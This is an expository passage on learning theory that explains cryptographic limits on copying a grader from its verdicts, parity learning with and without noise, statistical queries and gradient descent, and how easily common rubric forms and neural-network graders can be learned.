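In the argument so far, the learner depends on the grader for every verdict. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) describes graders for which the learner can itself make as many correctly labelled examples as it likes, but still cannot predict the next verdict.

In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. This relies on a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert without an extra piece of information, the trapdoor. In the RSA system, the public key consists of an exponent e and a number N, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt x, the sender computes the remainder when x^e is divided by N. Someone who knows the primes can calculate a second exponent d that reverses the operation.

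A toy version has N = 55, the product of 5 and 11, with e = 3 and d = 27. To encrypt 7, the sender cubes it to get 343, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, 13. To decrypt 13, the recipient raises it to the 27th power, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, 7.

Suppose a grader receives an encrypted number, decrypts it with d, and answers yes if the original was odd. Its verdict on 13 is yes. A learner that knows only 55 and 3 can create labeled examples without consulting the grader. For instance, it can encrypt 8 to get 17 and record the verdict on 17 as no, because 8 is even. With N this small, the learner could simply factor it. With primes of 1,024 bits, nobody knows how to factor N on a conventional computer. The learner can still create as many labeled examples as it wants, but they don't help it copy the grader.

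This follows from a theorem of Alexi and colleagues, which Kearns and Valiant use. Anyone who could efficiently guess whether the original number is odd, with a success rate above one half by even one over a polynomial in the key's length, could efficiently recover the whole number. An efficient learner whose copy beat a coin toss by that margin could therefore break RSA.

Kearns and Valiant contrast this with the one-time pad, an older system in which two people share a long table of random bits and use each bit once. An eavesdropper cannot learn to decode those messages either, even with unlimited computing power, because the table has no short description. In the public-key case, a small circuit containing d produces every verdict, so the examples contain all the information needed to make a copy.

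Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, use the term "white-box learning" for problems in which the learner receives the code of a program that generates its labelled examples. They relate it to inverting one-way functions. The RSA learner has such code, since the encryption program is public, but it lacks the program that computes the verdict from the input.

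### Moving the computation into the input

Kearns and Valiant show that a grader can be hard to copy even when its computation is short. Raising a number to the power d appears to require a long sequence of multiplications, so they do most of the work in advance and put the results into the input.

In the toy example, the grader would receive 13 along with the remainders of its second, fourth, eighth and sixteenth powers, which are 4, 16, 36 and 31. The secret exponent is 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, so the grader only has to multiply 31, 36, 4 and 13 and take the remainder, which is again 7. The exponent now determines only which of the received numbers the grader multiplies.

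The additional numbers don't help the learner, because it could have computed them itself by repeated squaring. If it could copy the new grader, it could copy the old one by first expanding each input. The expansion makes the inputs much longer. For primes of 1,024 bits, Kearns and Valiant's formula gives about 4.2 million bits per input. But the expanded length is still polynomial in the original length, so the expansion doesn't affect whether an algorithm counts as efficient.

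Beame, Cook and Hoover had shown that a circuit can multiply a list of numbers in depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length, where depth is the length of the longest chain of logic gates from input to output. This let Kearns and Valiant prove hardness for circuits of logarithmic depth, which can do the same things as Boolean formulas of polynomial size. They then extended the result to finite automata and to fixed-depth circuits of threshold gates. A finite automaton is a machine that reads its input once from left to right and stores only which of a limited number of states it is in. A threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, and Kearns and Valiant describe fixed-depth circuits of these gates as a simplified form of neural network.

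The results depend on at least one of three problems being hard: inverting RSA, factoring Blum integers, or recognising quadratic residues. A Blum integer is a product of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. A quadratic residue is a number that leaves the same remainder as some square when divided by N. The last column of the table covers results on queries, which are explained below.

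| Graders | Assumption | Can an efficient learner copy them with membership queries? |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits of polynomial size | One-way functions exist | No |
| Circuits of logarithmic depth; Boolean formulas | One of the three number problems is hard | No |
| Finite automata | One of the three number problems is hard | Yes |
| Threshold circuits of some constant depth | One of the three number problems is hard | No |

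For every row except the first, the basic result concerns random examples drawn from a particular distribution. Servedio describes a stronger result by Naor and Reingold for the last row. If factoring Blum integers is hard enough, depth-five circuits of majority gates can compute pseudorandom functions. No efficient learner can then copy these circuits, even if the inputs are uniform and the learner can make queries.

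A sufficiently simple grader is easier to copy. Constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can be learned on uniform inputs in quasi-polynomial time, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. Kharitonov showed that no learner can do much better, even with queries, if factoring random Blum integers is hard in a stronger sense.

The three assumptions are less certain than the assumption that one-way functions exist. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could factor integers efficiently, which would also break RSA. These results therefore apply only to learners on conventional computers. Later work uses other cryptosystems, including one based on lattice problems that gives a similar result for graders that require an input to pass several linear tests at once.

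### When queries help

Finite automata are hard to learn from random examples, but Dana Angluin's algorithm learns them easily using membership queries, which are queries about inputs the learner chooses. One of these automata can compute the RSA grader's verdicts from expanded inputs, but the algorithm doesn't threaten RSA because an eavesdropper without the key can't answer its queries. The eavesdropper can only make examples by starting from a message and encrypting it.

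A learner that can query the grader is more like an attacker who can choose encrypted messages and have them decrypted. Some encryption systems that resist eavesdroppers fail against such an attacker. Michael Rabin's system encrypts x as the remainder when x² is divided by N. Suppose N is 77 and the attacker squares 10 to get 100, which leaves a remainder of 23. If the attacker asks for a square root of 23 and receives 45, subtracting 10 gives 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. The attacker has now factored N and can decrypt every message.

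Angluin and Kharitonov (1991), in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, therefore use encryption systems that remain secure against chosen-ciphertext attack, in which the attacker may request decryptions before receiving the message it has to decode. They show how to turn a learner with queries into such an attacker. Each membership query becomes a decryption request, and the final test input becomes the message to decode. Naor and Yung had recently constructed a system that resists these attacks, and later versions work under any of the three assumptions in the table. Under any of those assumptions, then, no efficient learner can copy Boolean formulas or threshold circuits of sufficient constant depth, even with queries.

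Some graders that cannot be copied are only slightly more complex than ones that can. With queries, an efficient learner can copy a single finite automaton, but not a grader that passes an input only if several automata all accept it. Similarly, it can learn a formula that uses each variable only once, but not a requirement that three such formulas all hold. Angluin and Kharitonov left the case of two open. An auditor who has copied each part of a filter separately may therefore be unable to copy a filter that combines such parts and reveals only the final verdict.

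Angluin and Kharitonov give a second argument, based on digital signatures. Suppose a grader rejects every input that lacks a valid signature and applies some other rule to the rest. The learner may see signed texts among its random examples, but it cannot forge a signature on a new text. Whatever the other rule is, queries don't help the learner, because each one is either about a text whose verdict it already has or gets a rejection it could have predicted.

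This argument applies to rules made of conditions of the form "a or b or c" that must all hold, with no limit on the length of each condition. Such rules can check a signature if the input includes a step-by-step record of the checking computation, which again moves work into the input. In 1991, no one knew whether these rules could be learned from random examples. Angluin and Kharitonov proved that, if some one-way function resists even polynomial-size circuits, any such rules that are learnable with queries are also learnable without them, at least when a program of polynomial size generates the inputs.

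### If one-way functions did not exist

Hard problems in cryptography can be used to build graders that are hard to copy. Blum, Furst and colleagues (1993) proved a converse in *Cryptographic Primitives Based on Hard Learning Problems*, showing that if some efficiently computable class of graders is hard to copy on average, then one-way functions exist.

PAC learning requires success on every grader in the class. Blum and colleagues define learning "on average" by choosing the grader at random from a fixed distribution, choosing the inputs at random too, and measuring how often the learner correctly predicts the verdict on a fresh input. The distinction matters for cryptography because a learner might copy every grader with inputs of even length, and nearly all the others, yet still fail the PAC definition. A cipher based on that class would be useless, since most of its keys would be easy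 to break.

The function that takes a key and a list of inputs, and returns the inputs with the keyed grader's verdicts on them, is easy to compute. If no one-way functions exist, some efficient program can invert it for nearly all random keys and inputs. (Strictly, this holds for infinitely many input lengths, though perhaps not for all.) Given 9,300 random inputs and their verdicts, this program would return a key that fits them without searching through 2^128 keys. By the counting formula, such a key is very likely to give a copy with at most 1% error.

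Blum and colleagues also construct a pseudorandom generator directly from any class of graders that is hard to predict even slightly better than chance. If the inputs are uniform, the generator uses its random bits to choose a grader and a list of inputs, then outputs the inputs followed by the grader's verdicts. With a 128-bit key and 200 inputs of 128 bits each, it starts from 25,728 random bits and outputs 25,800, a gain of 72.

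Suppose some test could tell this output from random bits. If we replace the verdicts with coin tosses one at a time, the replacement at some position must change how often the output passes the test. To predict the verdict on a new input, a learner can put the input in this position and run the test twice, once with each possible verdict. If the results differ, the learner predicts the verdict that made the output look less random. Otherwise, it tosses a coin. This beats guessing by a detectable margin, which contradicts the assumption that the class was hard to predict.

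Apart from the technicality about input lengths, efficient graders that are hard to copy on average exist if and only if one-way functions exist. A proof that all efficient graders are learnable on average would therefore also break most of modern cryptography. The equivalence settles less about learnability under the PAC definition, because even if one-way functions did not exist, a few graders in a class might still defeat every efficient learner.

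Goldberg and colleagues survey recent work that reaches the same boundary through data compression. A keyed grader's first 10,000 verdicts have a short description, made up of the inputs' order, the 128-bit key and a small program, while a typical list of 10,000 coin tosses has no short description. Meta-complexity is the study of how hard it is to detect such differences. One of its standard problems is to decide whether a given string is the output of some program below a given length that finishes within a given time. An efficient solution would distinguish keyed verdicts from coin tosses and so break every pseudorandom function.

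Goldberg and colleagues describe many results in which a procedure that separates structured objects from random ones is enough to construct a learning algorithm, even though detecting that a short program exists seems easier than finding one a learner can use to make predictions. In those settings, a developer who could reliably detect hidden structure in a grader's verdicts could use that ability to build a copy of the grader.

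### Imitation without agreement

A weaker kind of imitation is possible for every grader, including one with a secret key. The simulator's verdicts may differ from the grader's on individual inputs, but no test in a chosen family can distinguish the two. Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved this in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (2009).

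Let each test t assign every input a number between 0 and 1, and let the simulator h give each input a probability of a positive verdict. For any grader f and any tolerance ε, there is a simulator such that every test in the family satisfies

|E[t(x) · (f(x) − h(x))]| ≤ ε,

where E is the average over the distribution of inputs. The simulator combines a number of tests proportional to at most 1/ε², so it is efficient if the tests are.

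The construction starts with h = 1/2 on every input. Whenever some test exceeds the tolerance, it adds ε · t(x) to h(x), or subtracts it if the difference has the opposite sign, then clips h to stay between 0 and 1. Each correction lowers the average squared difference between f and h by at least ε². That average starts at 1/4, so the process ends after at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, or 100 when ε is 0.05.

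For example, suppose half of all replies are long, and a grader blocks 70% of the long ones and 30% of the short ones for reasons the simulator cannot detect. One test picks out long replies, another picks out short ones, and the tolerance is 0.05. At the start, the first test gives a difference of 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.10. Two corrections raise h from 0.5 to 0.6 on long replies, which reduces the difference to 0.05. Two more lower h to 0.4 on short replies. The finished simulator passes both tests, but if it blocks replies at random with these probabilities, it agrees with the grader only 54% of the time. A copy that blocked every long reply and passed every short one would agree 70% of the time but fail both tests.

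The theorem guarantees that a simulator exists, but not that a developer can find it. If the list of tests is short, the developer can check each one on a sample of verdicts. If the tests include every circuit up to some size, finding one that still fails may be a hard problem.

If the grader computes a pseudorandom function, the process stops at its starting point, h = 1/2, because no efficient test chosen without the key has more than a negligible correlation with the verdicts. The resulting simulator tosses a fair coin for each new input and agrees with the grader half the time. If a test can submit the same input twice, the simulator must also store its earlier answers so that it can repeat them. Such a simulator can estimate how many posts the platform will send to review, but it cannot predict which ones.

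Real graders may use a key, or something that behaves like one, for only part of their work. Suppose a filter applies a simple rule to 90% of messages and a pseudorandom function to the other 10%. The filter is consistent, so its noise ceiling is 100%, but the best efficient copy reaches only about 95%. The copy would reach the same limit if the filter instead used a stored table of coin tosses for that 10%. No efficient test of the verdicts could tell the two filters apart, because such a test would break the pseudorandom function. A copy's failure on the remaining verdicts is therefore not evidence that they are arbitrary, since a rule that fits in a few lines of code can produce the same failure.

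## A grader that combines a few hidden features

Unlike a keyed grader, whose verdict depends on every bit of its input, many graders depend on only a few features, and the learner must find out which. Suppose a program records 100 yes-or-no features of each customer-service reply, and a grader bases its verdict on three of them. It might count them and block any reply that has at least two, or it might use their parity and block any reply that has an odd number. Assume for now that the inputs are uniform, meaning that each feature is present in half of all replies, independently of the others.

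A learner can find the points grader's features one at a time. The grader blocks 75% of the replies that have a given relevant feature, because it passes them only when the other two are absent. It blocks 25% of the replies that lack the feature. In a sample of 1,000 verdicts, chance would almost never produce a gap above 15 points for an irrelevant feature, so the three relevant features, with gaps of about 50 points, are easy to identify. The gap shrinks slowly as more features count, and is still about 25 points if the grader blocks replies with at least six of eleven features.

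With parity, no single feature helps predict the verdict. If a reply has one of the three features, the grader blocks it when the other two are both present or both absent, which happens half the time. If the reply lacks that feature, the grader blocks it when exactly one of the other two is present, which also happens half the time. Even someone who knew two of the three features could do no better than chance. Only the right set of three predicts the verdict, and there are 161,700 sets of three among 100 features. If the grader combined ten features instead, there would be about 1.7 × 10^13 possible sets.

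As with secret keys, searching for the hidden features takes more effort than collecting the verdicts. For sets of ten features, 51 random verdicts are enough to identify the right set with 99% confidence. A computer that checked a billion sets a second would check them all in about five hours, but it would need 17,000 years for sets of 20.

### Parity as a system of equations

There is a much faster method, provided that every verdict is correct. Let s₁ be 1 if the first feature counts and 0 if it doesn't, and define s₂, s₃ and so on in the same way. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the parity grader's verdict on x is s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ, with 1 for "block". Each verdict therefore gives a linear equation in the unknowns. Suppose there are four features (a greeting, a source, a price and a length over 200 words) and four verdicts:

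| Features present | Verdict | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| greeting, source | block | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| source, price, length | block | s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = 1 |
| greeting, price | pass | s₁ + s₃ = 0 |
| source, length | pass | s₂ + s₄ = 0 |

Adding the last equation to the one for source, price and length cancels s₂ and s₄ and leaves s₃ = 1. The equation for greeting and price then gives s₁ = 1, and the one for greeting and source gives s₂ = 0. The last equation then gives s₄ = 0, so the grader counts greetings and prices.

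This procedure is Gaussian elimination. With 100 features, 110 verdicts on random inputs determine the parity more than 99.9% of the time. Solving the equations takes about a million elementary steps, whether the parity covers three features or 70. As Servedio explains, finding a parity that fits the data is enough for PAC learning under any distribution of inputs.

Now suppose the grader makes one mistake, blocking the reply that has a source and runs over 200 words. The last equation becomes s₂ + s₄ = 1, and elimination gives a rule in which only sources count. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so this copy is no more accurate than a coin toss.

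Elimination adds equations together, so errors build up as the number of features grows. If each verdict has a 5% chance of being wrong, the sum of 50 verdicts is right only 50.3% of the time. With 100 features, a learner could instead draw sets of 100 verdicts until one has no errors, which would take about 170 attempts. With 1,000 features, it would take about 2 × 10^22 attempts.

Theorists call this problem learning parity with noise. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found the fastest known method for a constant error rate, which takes time 2^O(n/log n) for n features. Cryptographers have based encryption schemes on the belief that no efficient method exists. A grader that computes the parity of 500 out of 1,000 features with 5% random errors has a noise ceiling of 95%, but nobody knows a practical way to get a copy above 50% accuracy from the grader's verdicts on random inputs.

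Membership queries, which let the learner choose the inputs it submits, remove the difficulty. The learner submits an input, then submits it again with one feature changed. If the verdicts contain no errors, the verdict changes exactly when that feature counts. If each verdict has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the comparison gives the wrong result 9.5% of the time, so the learner repeats it on other inputs and takes the majority result. With 100 features and 21 comparisons per feature, the learner makes 4,200 queries and identifies the wrong set of features less than once in 10,000 attempts.

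### Statistical queries

Elimination fails because it relies on individual verdicts. In 1993, Michael Kearns proposed a type of learner that relies only on averages, which it gets by making statistical queries. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) defines a statistical query as a function q paired with a tolerance τ. The function assigns 1 or −1 to each pair of input and verdict. The learner receives some number within τ of the average of q(x, f(x)) over the distribution of inputs, where f(x) is the grader's verdict on x.

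A learner can estimate such an average from a sample of verdicts whose size is proportional to 1/τ². Kearns proved that any class learnable with efficient statistical queries stays efficiently learnable when every verdict has the same chance η, below one half, of being flipped. Flips multiply the correlation between a feature and the verdict by 1 − 2η, so the learner can correct for them by dividing by that factor. The striking-out method from the first section can be adapted to use statistical queries. The learner measures how often passed replies violate a condition, instead of deleting the condition at the first violation, so one mistaken pass makes little difference. Servedio reports that most known PAC methods have a version that uses statistical queries.

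Kearns also proved that parities have no such version. To see why, write verdicts as 1 and −1, and split the average in a query into two parts:

E[q(x, f(x))] = E[a(x)] + E[h(x) · f(x)],

where a(x) = (q(x, 1) + q(x, −1))/2 and h(x) = (q(x, 1) − q(x, −1))/2. The average of a(x) is the same for every grader, so the learner gains information only from the correlation between h and f.

On uniform inputs, different parities are uncorrelated, like perpendicular axes. By a version of Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of h's correlations with all 2^n parities therefore add up to the average of h², which is at most 1. So at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation with h of size τ or more. For all the others, E[a(x)] is an acceptable answer. If the learner always receives that answer, each query rules out at most 1/τ² candidates.

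With τ = 0.01, a query rules out at most 10,000 candidates, so finding a parity of ten features among 100 takes about 1.7 billion queries. If the parity may cover any number of features, there are 2^n candidates, and the number of queries grows exponentially with n at every tolerance a polynomial-size sample can achieve. Unlike the results on keyed graders, this one requires no unproven assumption, because it limits the information the learner receives rather than its computing power.

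The argument also works for rules that are nearly uncorrelated. Reyzin describes the statistical query dimension of a class as the largest number d of its rules whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d in size. Learning the class takes at least (dτ² − 1)/2 queries. Parities on n features have a statistical query dimension of 2^n but a VC dimension of only n, which is why a small sample is enough for elimination but not for a learner restricted to averages.

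### How far the limit applies to gradient descent

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights in the direction that most reduces the average error on a batch of examples. Because each adjustment uses an average, training resembles a series of statistical queries. The resemblance depends on the batch size b and on ρ, the precision to which the computer rounds the average. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) reports that batch training is no more powerful than statistical queries when b is much larger than log(n)/ρ². When b is below 1/(8ρ), batch training can imitate any efficient method that learns from examples, including Gaussian elimination.

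With ρ = 0.001, gradient descent can imitate elimination on batches of fewer than 125 examples, while the statistical-query limit is certain to apply only to batches of well over a million. Many batches used in practice are small enough to avoid the limit. But the proof uses networks specially designed so that training them carries out the steps of another algorithm, and nothing suggests that training an ordinary network would do so.

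Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, point out two further gaps between theory and practice. The proof allows the learner to be given the least helpful answer within the tolerance, but real gradients are not biased against the learner in this way. The proof also shows only that for each algorithm some parity is hard. In practice, networks fail even on one particular parity, such as the parity of all the features, although someone who knew the target could write it down.

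They close both gaps for one type of network by studying its gradients directly. Each hidden unit in the network switches on when a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold, and each feature xᵢ is either 1 or −1. The gradient for a unit's weight on feature i is proportional to the average of the parity times xᵢ over the inputs that switch the unit on. Since xᵢ² = 1, multiplying by xᵢ removes feature i from a parity that contains it and adds it to one that doesn't. Each gradient therefore measures how strongly the unit correlates with a parity of k − 1 or k + 1 features.

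For a unit with random weights and no offset, Shoshani and Shamir prove that the average squared correlation with a parity of k features is below 6e^(−k/4). The training they analyze includes a little random noise, which outweighs gradients this small, so the weights change almost at random. They conclude that a network with one hidden layer makes no meaningful progress on a large parity unless the number of steps grows exponentially with k, even though k + 1 hidden units are enough to compute the parity exactly. The theorem applies only to very large parities, and even for a run of 1,000 steps it gives no guarantee when k is below 125.

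A network can also stall without being trapped in a poor solution. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a model built as a binary tree and proves that, for parity, a broad class of false minima does not occur. A downhill path exists, but it can be so flat at the start that the gradient gives almost no information about which direction to follow.

### Experiments with sparse parities

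When k is small, a network can learn the parity from the same gradients. A random unit usually correlates slightly more strongly with a parity of k − 1 features than with one of k + 1, so the weights on relevant features receive slightly larger gradients. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, call this difference a Fourier gap and show that training gradually amplifies it.

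In one experiment, researchers trained 15 network configurations on parities of two, three or four features out of 10, 20 or 30. For each configuration, at least one learning rate led to 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of trials. The number of steps grew roughly as n^O(k), where n is the total number of features and k is the number in the parity. This is near the limit for statistical query algorithms. Accuracy usually stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. A random search over feature sets would sometimes succeed early, but no network did in a million trials, so the networks must have been making progress before their accuracy rose. On larger problems, the number of steps grew faster than expected from the smaller ones.

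Later experiments suggest roughly how many verdicts a network needs. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a network given ordinary training on about 300 examples learned a parity of three features out of 20 perfectly in all three runs. There are only 1,140 sets of that size, and 17 verdicts are enough to identify one with 99% confidence. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) used harder parities, which cover half of the features. With 8,000 examples, both a multilayer perceptron (a plain network of fully connected layers) and a small transformer learned the parity of eight features out of 16. With 80,000 examples, the perceptron learned the parity of 11 features out of 22, for which there are 705,432 possible sets.

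More data sometimes made the transformer worse. Given 10,000 training steps on fresh examples, Paren's transformer failed on every parity task with more than ten features in total. It learned more when it saw the same 8,000 examples repeatedly. The failures came from slow training, since with 80,000 examples and a longer run it learned the parity of nine features out of 18 perfectly. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, found a similar effect for six features out of 20. Training on 16,384 examples took about 100 times less computation than training on all 1,048,576 inputs. They attribute most of the gain to accidental patterns in a small sample, which make the network's output layer grow faster and thereby speed up learning in the layer below. Training first on a small set with random labels gave a comparable gain.

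A developer who wants to copy a grader should therefore try training repeatedly on a moderate number of verdicts before paying for more. Paren also found that the transformer coped better with wrong labels, which the perceptron tended to memorise, but that the perceptron made better use of extra data on complex parities. The comparison is rough because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings.

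A network can miss a parity when simpler cues partly predict the label. In another of Paren's experiments, one parity fully determined the label, while five simpler parities served as cues, each matching the label 60% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted nearly all the training labels but struggled to use the decisive parity once it covered five or more features hidden among at least ten, unless the five cues were very simple. A copy of a grader with both obvious and hidden criteria could fail in the same way, by learning the obvious ones and memorising the remaining verdicts.

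The theory and these experiments use uniform inputs, which are the hardest case for parity. Suppose each feature appears in only 10% of replies. If a reply has a given one of the three relevant features, the total is odd when the other two are both present or both absent, which happens 82% of the time. If it lacks that feature, the total is odd only 18% of the time. Each relevant feature then stands out as clearly as it would with a points grader. With ten relevant features the gap is about 13 points, but with 50 it is too small to notice. Dependence between features can also help. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) reports that, when the inputs formed clusters governed by three hidden variables, the number of examples needed to learn the parity of those variables stayed roughly constant as the inputs grew longer.

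### Methods for simpler rules

The correlations that reveal nothing about a parity can be enough to reconstruct other rules. With features and verdicts written as 1 and −1, every rule is a weighted sum of parities, and the weight on each parity is its correlation with the rule. The grader that blocks replies with at least two of three features is

f(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2,

if 1 stands for "present" and "block". The low-degree algorithm, which Linial, Mansour and Nisan introduced in 1989, estimates the weights for all sets of up to d features from random verdicts. It adds up the weighted parities and predicts the sign of the total. If the grader's average squared difference from some polynomial of degree d is at most ε on uniform inputs, the copy's error is at most proportional to ε, and the running time is n^O(d).

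With 100 features, the algorithm has 101 weights to estimate for d = 1 and 5,051 for d = 2, and it can estimate them all from the same verdicts. For the points grader, d = 1 is enough, because (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/2 has the right sign on every input. For a parity of ten features, every weight on a smaller set is zero, and the algorithm has to go through all 1.7 × 10^13 sets of ten. Because it uses only averages, the algorithm tolerates random errors in the verdicts. Servedio describes a variant by Kalai and colleagues that replaces the separate estimates with a regression. This variant also works agnostically, meaning that its error is close to the best that any rule in the class could achieve.

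Decision trees are harder to learn from random verdicts. A tree tests one feature at a time, and each result determines which feature it tests next. As Reyzin shows, a tree with seven tests can compute the parity of three features, so the relevant features can be hard to identify even in a small tree. The best general method for a tree with s leaves takes time n^O(log s).

For uniform inputs, Kushilevitz and Mansour used membership queries to reduce this to a polynomial in n, s and 1/ε. Their algorithm finds the large weights without listing every set of features. It divides the sets into those that include the first feature and those that don't, uses queries to estimate the total squared weight in each group, and discards any group whose total is below a threshold β. Then it divides the remaining groups by the second feature, and so on. The squared weights add up to 1, so at most 1/β groups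 can reach the threshold at any stage. For a tree with s leaves, the absolute values of the weights add up to at most s, so the large weights describe nearly all of the tree's behavior. Other query methods learn small trees under any distribution.

Queries save even more time when the grader applies an arbitrary rule to k of n features. The fastest known algorithm for learning from verdicts on uniformly random inputs, by Gregory Valiant, takes time of about n^(0.6k). For ten features out of 100, that is 10^12 steps before constants. With queries, the time is polynomial in n and 2^k, and 2^10 is only 1,024. Uniformly random inputs allow similar speed if the rule is monotone, meaning that adding a feature never turns a block into a pass, because each relevant feature then correlates with the verdict individually.

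### What this means for a written rubric

A learner can copy many rubrics from verdicts on random examples. A checklist is an "all of these" rule, so the striking-out method can learn it. If the rubric adds up points and compares the total with a pass mark, each verdict gives an inequality in the unknown point values, and linear programming finds values that satisfy all the inequalities.

Rubrics with exceptions to exceptions can be just as easy. Suppose a grader blocks medical advice unless it cites a source, but blocks it anyway if the source is a shop. This is a decision list, a series of checks in which the first one that applies settles the verdict:

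1. If there is no medical advice, pass.
2. If the source is a shop, block.
3. If there is a source, pass.
4. Otherwise, block.

Ronald Rivest's algorithm rebuilds such a list from the top. It looks for a feature whose presence or absence always goes with the same verdict in the sample. Here, replies without medical advice always pass, so this can be the first check. The algorithm removes those replies and repeats the search on the rest. The search always succeeds, because the earliest check in the grader's own list that applies to any remaining reply gives the same verdict to all the remaining replies it applies to. If each check may combine up to k features, the running time rises to n^O(k).

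| Form of rubric | Time with random verdicts, any inputs | Tolerates random errors? | Time with queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | polynomial | yes | polynomial |
| Points and a pass mark | polynomial | yes | polynomial |
| Exceptions to exceptions, one feature per check | polynomial | yes | polynomial |
| Decision tree with s leaves | n^O(log s) | yes | polynomial in n and s |
| Any rule on k features | about n^k | yes | polynomial in n and 2^k |
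| Parity of any number of features | polynomial | no known efficient method | polynomial |

A tree with eight leaves is still easy to learn, because log s is only 3. Ordinary rubrics do contain small parities, such as a requirement that the reply be formal if and only if the customer wrote formally. Neither of those two features predicts the verdict by itself when each is present half the time, but 100 features form only 4,950 pairs, so a developer can check them all. A parity of ten features would make a strange rubric, since a human grader would have to count the features and see whether the total was odd. For most written rubrics, finding the relevant features is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. If verdicts on random replies are not enough, the developer can write replies that differ in only one feature and compare their verdicts.

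Graders don't always follow their rubrics, and their departures may follow a pattern. For example, a moderator might ignore the checklist for certain combinations of topic and tone. *Reliably Learning the ReLU in Polynomial Time* (2016) cites a result by Feldman and Kothari that agnostically learning an "all of these" rule is at least as hard as learning a sparse parity with noise. So even if a checklist explains most of the verdicts, an efficient learner may not be able to find the best one.

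The methods in the table also assume that the learner sees the same features as the grader. In practice, a program has to read them from the text and will get some wrong, which is different from having errors in the verdicts. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) tested networks on simple logical rules with errors in the input features. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input in sequence, generally failed to learn the rules, and transformers learned only some of them. The paper attributes the transformers' failures to their bias toward rules whose output seldom changes when a single feature changes. Parity is the opposite extreme, because changing any one relevant feature always reverses the verdict.

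## A grader that is a neural network

Most automatic graders are neural networks. If the copy has the same architecture as the grader, meaning the same arrangement of units and connections, then giving it the grader's weights would make it reproduce every verdict. The developer can't see those weights when the grader is opaque, so they have to search for weights that work by training the copy on verdicts. That search can fail even though a solution exists.

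For example, a small network can compute parity exactly, but gradient descent struggles to learn it when the parity depends on many features. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* points out that any larger class of networks that includes the parities inherits this difficulty. Some other models have no such gap between computing a rule and learning it. A kernel method predicts by comparing a new input with its stored training examples, so evaluating it takes about as much work as training it, and it can quickly learn any rule it can quickly evaluate.

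The same paper bounds how flat the loss can become in its tree-shaped model. When the model has half learned a parity of n features, the loss around it can be flat to order n/2 or higher. With 40 features, a step of length 0.1 in the best direction would reduce the loss by roughly 0.1²⁰, which is far too little for gradient descent to make useful progress.

### Several linear tests at once

The points grader with a pass mark, which linear programming can learn, accepts the inputs whose weighted total passes a threshold. Theorists call such a set a halfspace. If a reply must pass several such tests, each with its own weights and pass mark, the replies that pass form an intersection of halfspaces. A network with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between input and output, can compute the verdict.

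In *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, Klivans and Sherstov proved that if certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient learner can copy all intersections of n^ε halfspaces on n features, for any constant ε above zero. With ε = 1/2, 10,000 features would correspond to 100 halfspaces. The theorem applies whatever form the copy takes, and it rules out even a small advantage over guessing.

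The proof uses the same public-key argument as Kearns and Valiant's, but with a different cipher. The hard part is fitting decryption into such a simple grader. In one of Oded Regev's ciphers, the private key amounts to a number A, and the recipient decrypts a number W by computing A × W. The message was 0 if the product is less than 1/4 from a whole number, and 1 otherwise.

The product can be enormous, but only its fractional part matters, so the grader can drop whole numbers as it goes. Take A = 0.3 and W = 11, which is 1 + 2 + 8. The full product is 3.3. The grader can instead add the fractional parts of 0.3 × 1, 0.3 × 2 and 0.3 × 8, which are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, for a total t of 1.3. With four-bit numbers t never exceeds 1.5, so a message decrypts to 1 only if t is between 0.25 and 0.75 or between 1.25 and 1.75. A grader that passes encrypted zeros needs two tests:

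(t − 0.25)(t − 0.75) > 0 and (t − 1.25)(t − 1.75) > 0.

Here t fails the second test, so the message was 1.

Each test contains t², and therefore products of pairs of bits, which a halfspace cannot compute. Klivans and Sherstov solve this by adding the products to the input as extra features, much as Kearns and Valiant added powers to their inputs. Most combinations of these features never occur, so the theorem doesn't show that these graders are hard to copy on uniformly random inputs. The same method covers polynomial-size networks of majority gates with one hidden layer.

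A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the underlying problems involve finding approximately shortest vectors between grid points. An efficient method that solved even a modest fraction of cases would solve them all, but nobody has shown that this is true of factoring. Unlike factoring, these problems also have no known efficient quantum algorithm.

*Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Tiegel, 2026) reduced the number of tests needed for hardness to anything that grows faster than log log N, where N is the number of features. This requires the stronger assumption that even quantum algorithms need exponential time for the lattice problems. For a million features, log log N is about 2.6, but a theorem about growth rates doesn't determine what happens at any particular size.

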